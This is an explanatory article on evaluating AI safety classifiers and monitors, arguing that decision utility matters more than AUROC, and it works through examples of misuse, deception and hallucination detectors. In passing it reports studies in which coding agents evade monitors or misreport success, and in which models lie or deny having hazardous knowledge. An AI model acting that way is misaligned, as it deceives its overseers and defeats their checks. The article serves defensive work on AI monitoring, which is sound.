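# Evaluating AI safety classifiers by decision utility rather than AUROC

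## Safety classifiers, their scores and the decisions made on them

A safety classifier scores each prompt, answer or action of an AI model by how likely it is to be harmful, deceptive or wrong. Developers run these classifiers alongside chatbots and coding agents, and researchers also call them monitors or detectors. The score has no effect until someone picks a threshold. The classifier flags any case that scores at or above the threshold, and a person or another program then responds, for example by blocking the request, stopping the agent or warning the reader.

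Researchers usually compare safety classifiers by AUROC, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the scores rank bad cases above good ones. AUROC doesn't depend on what action a flag triggers or how much harm a wrong flag does. Evaluation by decision utility weighs the benefit of correct flags against the harm of wrong ones, given the action they trigger.

### What a flag sets off

**Misuse detectors** look for people trying to get dangerous help from a model, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The usual response is to block the request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes small, separate AI systems that read the traffic of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. When one of them detects a potentially harmful cybersecurity request, Fable 5 does not respond. The user gets a notice, and the request goes to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's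 biology safeguards* (2026) describes the same fallback for biology. After a false alarm, the user therefore usually gets a worse answer rather than no answer.

Other developers put more steps between the flag and the block. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations touching on biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which does the blocking. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations (the internal numbers a network computes on the way to its output). A flag from one of these pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate system checks the content, and the text resumes if the system finds nothing harmful. OpenAI may also escalate whole accounts to automated or manual review, and in the worst cases ban them. A wrong ban therefore harms the user much more than a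 wrong flag at the first step, which causes a short delay.

**Deception detectors** monitor the model itself for signs that it is hiding what it does, misreporting its results or going beyond its instructions. OpenAI runs a misalignment monitor on Astra that reads the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and its actions, and can pause or end a conversation when it detects something potentially severe. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the system may occasionally stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, harm can also happen before the conversation is paused.

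OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter rule for the company's own training and testing. A top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule reflects a judgement that an unnecessary pause is less harmful than ignoring a true alert.

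**Error detectors** look for wrong answers, including hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact or in the source material. A system tends to respond more gently to a suspected error, by warning the reader, abstaining from answering or checking again. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tests a detector that scores an answer at 31 points while the model is still producing it, so that a system could ask for verification before anyone relies on the answer.

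The check can also be another model. To audit a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, *MAM-AI* (2026) first ran a hallucination detector that caught nearly every hallucination, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct, depending on the version of the system under test. A second model then reread every flagged answer and removed the false alarms, many of which were refusals or incomplete answers. A detector whose flags are wrong about half the time is tolerable when a flag only triggers a second reading that takes little compute, but it would be much less tolerable if every flag withheld an answer from a midwife. *HALT* (2026), which presents another hallucination detector, recommends that people in safety-critical settings also review unflagged answers, because users may take a low score as a guarantee that the answer is correct.

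The boundaries between these kinds are loose. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies one alarm rule to both wrong solutions of mathematics problems and harmful conversations. It lists the same possible responses for both, which are halting the output, escalating to a stronger checker, or bringing in a human. The calculations for flags are the same in every case, but how serious each mistake is differs.

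### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Scores come in several forms. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, have a language model rate an agent's behaviour for suspicion from 1 to 10 and take the mean of repeated ratings. They treat the threshold as adjustable, to be set according to how many false alarms human reviewers can handle. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on probes, small models that take the activations of a larger model as input and return a number between 0 and 1. That number can be read as a probability of harm only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. With a calibrated probe, about eight in ten cases that score 0.8 are harmful.

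Not every system uses one score and one threshold. Kramár and colleagues also test a cascade with two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is at or above the upper one, and sends it to a full language model if the score is in between. Schirmer and colleagues use scores on which low means unsafe, so they raise an alarm when the score falls below the threshold. The direction of the scale makes no substantive difference, and from here on a high score means a suspicious case. Some monitors give no graded score. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, ask language models only for a verdict of misbehaviour or no misbehaviour.

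Either way, each case ends up flagged or not, and in truth it either has the property sought or lacks it. A case that has it is a positive case, however unwelcome the property. That gives four outcomes:

| | Positive case | Negative case |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | True positive (TP), a catch | False positive (FP), a false alarm |
| No flag | False negative (FN), a miss | True negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from the counts.

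- The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, TP/(TP + FN). Other names for it are recall, sensitivity and power. Yang and colleagues report its complement, the miss rate, which is 1 − TPR.
- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of negative cases that the classifier flags, FP/(FP + TN). Many papers call it the false alarm rate.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, TP/(TP + FP).
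- The **base rate**, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are positive. Its symbol is π.

It is easy to mix up the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. The denominator of the false positive rate is all the negative cases, most of which nobody ever looks at. The share of wrong flags is 1 − precision, and it is what a reviewer actually experiences. When negative cases vastly outnumber positive ones, a false positive rate of 1% can go together with a queue in which nearly every flag is wrong. The exact relation is

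precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Error rates also depend on what counts as one case. Pramod and colleagues, like Schirmer and colleagues, count a whole conversation as flagged if the monitor flags any step in it, so a long conversation gives the monitor many chances to be wrong. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, each independently of the others, it would flag about half of all harmless conversations of 70 messages. Real mistakes are not independent, so the true figure would differ. Papers report both per-message and per-conversation false positive rates, which are different quantities.

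The base rate is the hardest of the four to carry over from a benchmark to real-world use. Yang and colleagues pair each of their 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a benign one, so their benchmark's base rate is 50%. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark built to study it. They reject the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because it changes with the base rate.

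There are few figures from actual use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitors and severe misreporting of success, each in around 2% of sessions. Worse behaviour may be far rarer. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI's internal monitor had covered tens of millions of coding trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories, and no real conversation reached the highest level. This alert rate differs from the base rate of misbehaviour because many alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, and the count excludes anything the monitor missed.

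### Moving the threshold

Suppose that a monitor rates 100 harmful and 1,000 benign conversations from 1 to 10. It gives 9 or 10 to 40 of the harmful ones and 10 of the benign ones, 7 or 8 to 30 and 40, 4 to 6 to 20 and 150, and 1 to 3 to the remaining 10 and 800. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these results:

| Flag at a score of | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 40% | 1% | 80% |
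| 7 or more | 70% | 5% | 58% |
| 4 or more | 90% | 20% | 31% |
| 1 or more (everything) | 100% | 100% | 9% |

Each row gives one point on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which has the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A monitor that scored at random would follow the diagonal between those corners, and a perfect one would pass through the top left corner, where it catches every harmful case and raises no false alarms. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve.

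Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the true and false positive rates both rise or stay the same. The trade-off exists because the scores of harmful and benign cases overlap, and in some fields the overlap is large. Kramár and colleagues note that prompts for cyberattacks closely resemble common and valuable requests for help with cyber defence.

Anthropic deliberately chose a point on such a curve when it set the safeguards for Fable 5. It sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger even on some requests that it knows are likely benign, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this extra band a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting more blocked benign requests in return for fewer missed harmful ones. It went further in biology, launching the model with almost all queries on the subject blocked,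 which is close to the end of the curve where every request is flagged.

In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to the weaker model. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that the classifier learns from and retrained it, which produces a new classifier with a new ROC curve, rather than just changing the threshold. A retrained classifier can raise fewer false alarms and still catch as many harmful requests, whereas raising the threshold of an old classifier never catches more of them and usually catches fewer. Either change can reduce the number of flags, so telling a better classifier from a more lenient one also requires the true positive rate.

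### Two monitors

In a simplified comparison, two monitors read the same 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. Each monitor gives every conversation either a high or a low score, and the operator flags those that score high.

**Monitor A**

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 500 | 999 | 1,499 |
| Low score | 500 | 998,001 | 998,501 |
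| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

**Monitor B**

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Low score | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Monitor A has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. For Monitor B, the rates are 95% and 5%. One in three of A's flags is correct (500/1,499, a precision of 33.4%), compared with about one in 54 of B's (950/50,900, or 1.9%).

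On a typical benchmark nobody would notice this gap. If both monitors kept their true and false positive rates while the base rate changed, their precision would be as follows:

| Base rate | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced benchmark | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| 2%, as for severe misreporting by coding agents | 91.1% | 27.9% |
| 0.1%, as in the example | 33.4% | 1.9% |

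B may still be the better monitor despite its low precision. It catches 450 harmful conversations that A misses, but it also raises 48,951 more false alarms. If every flagged conversation goes to a human reader, A produces 1,499 conversations to read and B produces 50,900. If a flag instead switches the user to a somewhat weaker model, nobody has to read anything, and B's extra false alarms lead to tens of thousands of slightly worse answers. Which monitor is better depends on what a flag does and on how serious the missed harm is, which could be anything from a rude joke to help with a weapon.

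Researchers in clinical prediction, the branch of medical statistics that estimates a patient's risk of having or developing a disease, have faced the same question for two decades. A model may rank patients well and still lead doctors to order too many or too few biopsies. One measure from this work is net benefit, the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive weighted by the harm it does.

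## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. A detector that scores every harmful conversation above every benign one has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score benign cases higher, so it would do better with its scores reversed. Statisticians also call AUROC the concordance probability or c statistic.

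The monitor that rated 100 harmful and 1,000 benign conversations from 1 to 10 gives 100,000 pairs of one harmful and one benign conversation. If we treat each of its four score bands as a single level, each of the 40 harmful conversations in the top band ranks above 990 benign ones and ties with 10. With one point for ranking above and half a point for a tie, each scores 995 points, or 39,800 for all 40. The lower bands add 29,100, 17,500 and 4,000. The total is 90,400 out of 100,000, an AUROC of 0.904.

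The area under the ROC curve comes to the same number. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), which covers failure monitors for robots, writes it as an integral:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR d(FPR)

In the example, the areas under the four segments of the curve are 0.002, 0.022, 0.120 and 0.760, which again add up to 0.904. AUROC is therefore also the average true positive rate across all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally.

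If a monitor gives only two scores, its ROC curve consists of two straight lines that meet at one point, and the area is exactly

AUROC = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2.

Monitor A catches 50% of harmful conversations with a false positive rate of 0.1%, so its AUROC is (0.5 + 0.999)/2, or about 0.75. Monitor B catches 95% with a false positive rate of 5%, so its AUROC is 0.95. A's AUROC is lower because it gives half of the harmful conversations the same low score as nearly all the benign ones.

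By AUROC, then, B is much better, even though it raises about 109 more false alarms than A for each extra catch.

### What the average hides

Most of the false positive rates that go into the average are too high for anyone to use. In the example with ratings from 1 to 10, rates above 20% contribute 0.76 of the AUROC of 0.904. On a million mostly benign conversations, a monitor with a false positive rate of 20% raises about 200,000 false alarms. Rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01. A detector that caught nothing until its false positive rate reached 1%, and then caught everything, would have an AUROC of 0.99. At a base rate of 0.1%, its 9,990 highest-scoring conversations out of a million would all be benign.

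The gap is smaller for real detectors, but still large. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) trained probes to spot conversations in which a model's output could lead to significant harm. The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, yet the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%.

Choosing by AUROC can also lead a team to pick the wrong model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, gives an illustrative example with two prediction models whose AUROCs are 0.7695 and 0.7471. A team sees a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, and loses $10 on each false alarm and $100 on each miss. If it can check only 5,000 cases, the model with the higher AUROC finds 562 positives and the other finds 603, so choosing by AUROC costs the team about $4,500 a month. This reversal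 occurs at the tightest review capacity in the comparison.

AUROC does not depend on the base rate either, because the true positive rate uses only positive cases and the false positive rate only negative ones. Monitor A's precision drops as harmful conversations become rarer, but its AUROC stays at 0.75. This is partly an advantage, since researchers can measure AUROC on a balanced test set, as McKenzie and colleagues did, without knowing how rare harmful conversations are in practice.

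The advantage holds only if the cases within each class resemble those in real use. AUROC is an average over negative cases, so including many easy ones raises it. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 against benign requests that look suspicious, and 0.999 against requests for recipes and holiday plans. If nine in ten benign requests are easy, its overall AUROC is 0.98, but nearly all its false alarms will come from the suspicious-looking ones. Selecting test cases can also raise AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues removed examples that a language model had rated as ambiguous, which probably made their test sets easier to rank than real conversations.

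AUROC does not account for how much harm each kind of error does, so it is the same whether a flag delays an answer or bans the user. *The Misuse of AUC* (2023), which examines risk scores in several high-impact domains, argues that comparisons by AUROC hide choices that policymakers should be making. The same concern applies to a monitor that decides which users get an answer.

Finally, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but doctors who relied on the new probabilities would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. Similarly, if the operator of a misuse monitor blocks requests with at least a 10% chance of being harmful, dividing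 the scores by 100 would let every request through, because even a request that should score 0.9 would score 0.009.

An operator who sets the threshold by looking at the scores can divide the threshold by 100 too. The omission matters when someone uses the scores without adjusting the threshold, as researchers fairly often do. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes for deception with a default threshold of 0.5. In one dataset, a model pressured by a harmful request picks answers that it has shown it believes to be false. On this dataset, two probes had an AUROC of 0.64, but at the default threshold one caught 96% of the deceptive answers and the other caught 39%. A third probe, with an AUROC of 0.62, caught none.

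### Error costs that come from the model

In 2009 the statistician David Hand showed that AUROC does contain error costs if one reads it as a measure of decisions, and that they come from the model under evaluation. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state the result in terms of regret, the average harm per case compared with a perfect classifier. Let a false alarm do harm t and a miss do harm 1 − t. If t is 0.01, for example, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. With calibrated probabilities, the best policy is to flag every case whose probability is at least t, and the regret is

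R(t) = t × (1 − π) × FPR(t) + (1 − t) × π × (1 − TPR(t)),

where π is the base rate and FPR(t) and TPR(t) are the rates at that threshold. Now draw a case at random, use the model's own prediction for that case as t, work out the regret, and repeat this for all cases. Hand's result is that

AUROC = 1 − (average regret) / (2π(1 − π)).

The two monitors show what this means. Suppose that each score stands for the true share of harmful conversations among those that receive it. These are the error costs that go into each monitor's AUROC:

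| Monitor and score | Weight (share of all cases) | t (share of these that are harmful) | False alarms as bad as one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 0.15% | 33.4% | 2 |
| A, low | 99.85% | 0.05% | 1,996 |
| B, high | 5.09% | 1.87% | 53 |
| B, low | 94.91% | 0.005% | 18,981 |

For A, the average regret is 0.0005005 and 2π(1 − π) is 0.001998, which gives 0.7495 again. But this calculation nearly always counts a miss by A as about as bad as 2,000 false alarms, while it mostly counts a miss by B as being as bad as 19,000. The operator, the users and the possible harm are the same for both, so there is no reason to use different ratios.

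*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) calls AUROC "fundamentally incoherent" for this reason. It favours Hand's H measure, which applies the same predetermined distribution of error costs to every classifier. According to *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), defenders of ROC analysis reject Hand's assumptions as unnatural and show that AUROC is consistent under slightly different ones that do not involve guessing a distribution of costs.

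AUROC is coherent as a probability about pairs of cases, because that probability doesn't involve costs. Hand's objection applies when someone uses AUROC to predict how good the resulting decisions will be.

Flores and colleagues consider AUROC suitable for one kind of decision, in which a team must flag a fixed number of cases but does not yet know the number. Using the score of a random case as the threshold flags a random share of the traffic, anywhere from none to all of it. A review team whose budget changes from month to month loosely fits this description, though hardly any team could review half of all conversations. When each case can be decided separately, as with blocking a request, they recommend other measures, such as net benefit if the threshold is known and the Brier score if it is uncertain.

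Their survey suggests that few researchers choose this way. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the papers on binary classifiers used it, and AUROC was second. AUROC was the most common at CHIL. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules such as the Brier score. Accuracy also has a hidden assumption, that a false alarm is exactly as bad as a miss.

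Engineers working on radar developed the ROC curve in the early 1950s, and psychologists and then radiologists adopted it. A 1989 paper proposed it for machine learning. Popular methods of that period gave badly miscalibrated probabilities, as Flores and colleagues note, so AUROC was useful because it needed only the ranking.

### AUPRC and partial AUROC

When positives are rare, many researchers switch to AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. Precision falls when false alarms far outnumber true positives, so AUPRC seems to measure exactly what AUROC leaves out.

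For the two monitors it certainly changes the verdict. These figures use average precision, a common approximation of AUPRC that adds up the precision at each threshold, weighted by the gain in recall:

| Base rate | AUROC of A | AUROC of B | Average precision of A | Average precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 2% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

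B has the higher average precision on a balanced benchmark, and A does when harmful conversations are rare. Average precision depends on the base rate but doesn't account for the consequences of each error, so A's higher score at a base rate of 0.1% doesn't show that it is the better monitor. If a flag only triggers a second check that takes few resources and a miss could help someone build a weapon, 109 false alarms may be well worth one extra catch.

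McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show mathematically how the two metrics differ. Both use the false positive rates found by setting the threshold at each positive case's score in turn. AUROC is 1 minus the average of these rates. To get AUPRC, one divides each rate by the share of all cases flagged at that threshold, averages the results, multiplies by the share of cases that are negative, and subtracts from 1. Because few cases score above a high threshold, the division gives much more weight to false alarms at the top of the ranking.

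A ranking of four cases shows the effect. From highest score to lowest, they are benign, harmful, benign and harmful, which gives an AUROC of 0.25 and an average precision of 0.50. Swapping either the top two cases or the bottom two raises AUROC to 0.50, but average precision rises to 0.75 with the top swap and only to 0.58 with the bottom one.

AUPRC suits searches in which only the top of the list matters and false positives are expensive, such as choosing a few molecules for laboratory tests. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missed positives are the greater concern, because the positives most likely to be missed have low scores, and AUPRC gives those the least weight. This is a good argument against AUPRC but a weaker one for AUROC, which doesn't give low-scoring positives extra weight either.

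They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups with a higher base rate. In simulations with base rates of 5% in one group and 1% in the other, choosing changes by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the first group, and in one set-up it worsened the ranking within the second. Results on real datasets were milder and mixed. For a misuse monitor, the two groups could be a common kind of misuse and a rare but more dangerous one.

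The belief that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data is nonetheless widespread. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

Van Calster and colleagues object to AUPRC for different reasons. It leaves out true negatives, which in medicine are the healthy people spared a treatment, and it mixes a measure of ranking with an unstated judgement about usefulness. They accept that true negatives may not matter in some non-medical uses. This arguably applies to a review queue, because its staff see only the flagged cases. But true negatives matter a great deal when a flag blocks a request, because they are the users who got their answer.

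Partial AUROC measures the area under only part of the ROC curve, for example up to a false positive rate of 10%. Dividing this area by the width of the range gives the average true positive rate within it. This excludes false positive rates at which nobody would run a monitor, but someone has to choose the limit, and that choice can determine which monitor scores higher. With a limit of 1%, the average true positive rate is about 48% for Monitor A and 10% for Monitor B. With a limit of 10%, it is 52% for A and 71% for B.

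Van Calster and colleagues see no decision-theoretic basis for such limits. Whether a false positive rate is tolerable depends on the base rate and on how many positive cases the model detects, so a limit fixed in advance can lead to very different trade-offs in different settings. Flores and colleagues add that the model's own scores still determine the weights on error costs within the chosen range.

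Partial AUROC can show when the monitor with the higher AUROC is the worse choice. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports an exploratory experiment with a monitor trained to do well at false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold set for a 10% limit it caught 81.1% of positive cases instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. However, a version trained for a 5% limit caught only 57.4% instead of 71.9%. The experimenters had also already looked at the test results, so the improvement at 10% may be partly luck.

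### The case for AUROC

The most thorough defence comes from medical statistics, where researchers have worried about harmful decisions for longer than in AI safety. Van Calster and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), review 32 measures and sort them into five domains:

- **Discrimination** is how well the model separates positive from negative cases. AUROC belongs here.
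- **Calibration** is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.
- **Overall performance** is how close the probabilities come to the actual outcomes, which depends on both discrimination and calibration.
- **Classification** is how well the model sorts cases at one threshold. Accuracy, precision and the F1 score belong here.
- **Clinical utility** is whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm, given what each error costs.

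They conclude that "there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading". It has a clear meaning, and no false set of probabilities has a higher expected AUROC than the true ones, though some can tie. In their view, critics who fault AUROC for ignoring error costs are expecting a measure of discrimination to measure utility. They also think that critics confuse rare outcomes with costly errors, although errors on a rare outcome can have any cost.

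But they also say that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. They consider four things essential to report: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot showing predicted probabilities separately for positive and negative cases. In an earlier exchange over ROC curves, Van Calster was blunter about decisions, saying that performance "has to be conditional on a risk threshold".

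This defence seems right, but it gives little support for choosing a monitor by AUROC alone. AUROC is useful for diagnosis. If it is low, the detector needs better information, because neither a new threshold nor recalibration can repair the ranking. AUROC is also a safe way to compare two detectors when one ROC curve lies above the other everywhere, since the higher curve is then at least as good for any base rate, however false positives and false negatives are weighted. But the curves of Monitors A and B cross at a false positive rate of about 2.7%, which the operator could not tell from the AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.95.

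Safety researchers often give AUROC a larger role. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a detector of alignment failures, makes it the primary metric because it measures ranking independently of the threshold. The paper also reports F1, the only one of the 32 measures to fail both of Van Calster and colleagues' tests. F1 does not reward true probabilities for most thresholds, and it neither is purely statistical nor properly weighs the consequences of errors.

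Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, argue that ranking is what matters in monitoring. They add that accuracy needs a fixed threshold, and that no single threshold suits different kinds of probe because their scores have different scales. This is a real problem, but evaluators can also solve it without AUROC, by giving each probe its own threshold, set so that all the probes have the same false positive rate, and comparing their true positive rates.

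McKenzie and colleagues accept that their probes catch too few positives at a 1% false positive rate to work alone where false alarms directly affect users. But a probe used as a first stage only has to pass suspicious cases to a stronger model, so they consider false positive rates of 20% to 40% reasonable. Much more of the ROC curve is relevant for such a filter.

Still, this argument supports considering only a range of false positive rates, not the whole curve. At a rate of 20%, the filter sends about 200,000 benign conversations in every million to the second model, and at 40% it sends about 400,000. The operator can work out whether it can afford to check that many. It then needs to know how many harmful conversations the filter misses at that rate, since those never reach the second model. Rates above 40% remain irrelevant, but they make up three fifths of the AUROC average.

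The base rate also affects how the filter should be designed. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases with scores nearest the median to the second model. On a balanced test set, those are plausibly the uncertain cases. But in traffic where one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the median conversation is benign, and the cases worth checking have scores near the top. The researchers say they would not recommend this routing in a deployed system.

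Some researchers use AUROC without having a monitor in mind. Moustafa and colleagues study how models represent lies internally, and they explicitly leave the false positive rates needed for deployment to later work. For their question, AUROC is a good measure, and better than recall at a fixed threshold. In one of their datasets, models deny having hazardous knowledge that they do have. Most probes caught 0% or 1% of these lies at the default threshold, which could mean that they had found no signal. But their AUROCs, mostly between 0.12 and 0.19, show that they did separate lies from honest answers and usually gave the lies lower scores. This is a discovery about the model, but it doesn't help an operator, who doesn't know in advance which kind of lie to expect and so can't tell when to reverse the scores.

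The same experiments show that a classifier's AUROC in one setting may be a poor guide to its AUROC in the next. One simple probe, reading the same layer of the same model, had AUROCs of 0.76, 0.40, 0.64 and 0.14 on four datasets of lies. Clinical models vary less, but the variation still matters. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 469 models and found that a model's AUROC typically varies by around 0.05 between settings. A model with an average AUROC of 0.7 can therefore have anything from 0.6 to 0.8 in a particular setting, a range the researchers describe as poor to good. More studies in other places do not narrow this range for a new hospital, so the researchers urge developers to test a model in the setting where people will use it.

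## Detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate or review budget

AUROC averages over many false positive rates that nobody would accept, so the usual first remedy is to pick one acceptable rate and report the share of positive cases the detector catches there. "TPR at 1% FPR" is the true positive rate at the threshold that flags 1% of negative cases. At that rate, Monitor A catches 50% of harmful conversations and Monitor B only 19%, although B has the higher AUROC. (B gives only two scores, so it can reach 1% only if the operator flags a random fifth of its high-scoring conversations.) At a 5% rate, A catches 52% and B catches 95%, so the remedy depends on someone choosing the right rate.

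### The argument from privacy attacks

Researchers on privacy attacks have made the most detailed case for using very low false-alarm rates. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular example, such as a patient's record, was in a model's training data. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) criticized studies of these attacks for reporting accuracy, and precision and recall for members, but not the false-alarm rate. That rate was high, and in practice most examples are not members.

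*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both are 50.05% accurate overall, but the first completely breaches some users' privacy, while the second is practically useless. AUROC hides this difference too. If an attack ranks 0.1% of members above every non-member and orders everyone else at random, its AUROC is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5, or 0.5005.

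They found a similar problem in a real attack, which guesses that an example is a member of the training set if the model's error on it is small. Against an image classifier, the attack was 60% accurate on a balanced test. But among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where the attack should be most certain, only 48% were members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members. Its accuracy came largely from recognising non-members, which is of little use to an attacker.

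Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes and, as an optional summary, reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. On ordinary axes, false positive rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the plot's width. On logarithmic axes, every factor of ten gets the same width, so the range from 0.01% to 0.1% is as easy to read as 10% to 100%, and random guessing is still a straight diagonal. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a "growing consensus" that average accuracy is not a meaningful measure of membership inference attacks.

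Researchers have since applied the proposal to classifiers that look for misaligned behaviour in AI models, where rare events also matter a lot. Publishing true positive rates at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% would also make it easy to compare a new detector with existing ones. When several detectors all have AUROCs of about 0.99, the differences that matter are in a corner of the plot too small to read, so someone with a new detector can't tell whether it is better.

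False alarms are a problem for both privacy attacks and safety monitoring, but misses are much worse in safety monitoring. A privacy attacker who identifies a few people with certainty has succeeded, however many others the attack misses, whereas a misuse monitor that catches one harmful request in a thousand with certainty has failed because the other 999 get through. A false-alarm rate as low as 0.001% therefore isn't automatically the right one for safety monitoring.

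### From a false positive rate to precision

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but how many flags are wrong depends on the base rate. The precision formula is easiest to read as odds, the number of correct flags for each wrong one:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

The first ratio on the right is how many positive cases there are for each negative one. The second is how many times likelier the detector is to flag a positive case than a negative one. With a false positive rate of 1%, a perfect true positive rate makes the second ratio 100, and nothing can raise it further. The table shows what this means for a million cases:

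| Base rate | False alarms | Precision if TPR is 50% | Precision if TPR is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

If the base rate among a million cases falls from 1% to 0.01%, the number of positive cases falls from 10,000 to 100, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. At the lower base rate, a detector with a 1% false positive rate is wrong in about 99 of 100 flags, even if it catches every positive case. For most flags to be correct, the false positive rate must be below about π × TPR, where π is the base rate and TPR is the true positive rate. A detector that catches half of the positive cases at a base rate of 0.01% would need a false positive rate below about 0.005%.

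Computer security has had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Analysts who face so many false alarms start to suppress whole classes of alerts or skim by severity, which makes attacks easier to miss.

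Some AI safety benchmarks now correct for the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict an unethical act at the end of an AI agent's plan from the harmless-looking steps before it. It pairs ethical with unethical plans, so half of its cases are positive. To get a more realistic figure, *PreAct-Bench* recalculates precision from the measured true and false positive rates, assuming a base rate of 8%. At that base rate, a detector that catches 90% of positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones has a precision of 44%, compared with 90% on the balanced set.

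They call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the models they evaluated met both requirements. Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but its precision was 35%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31%.

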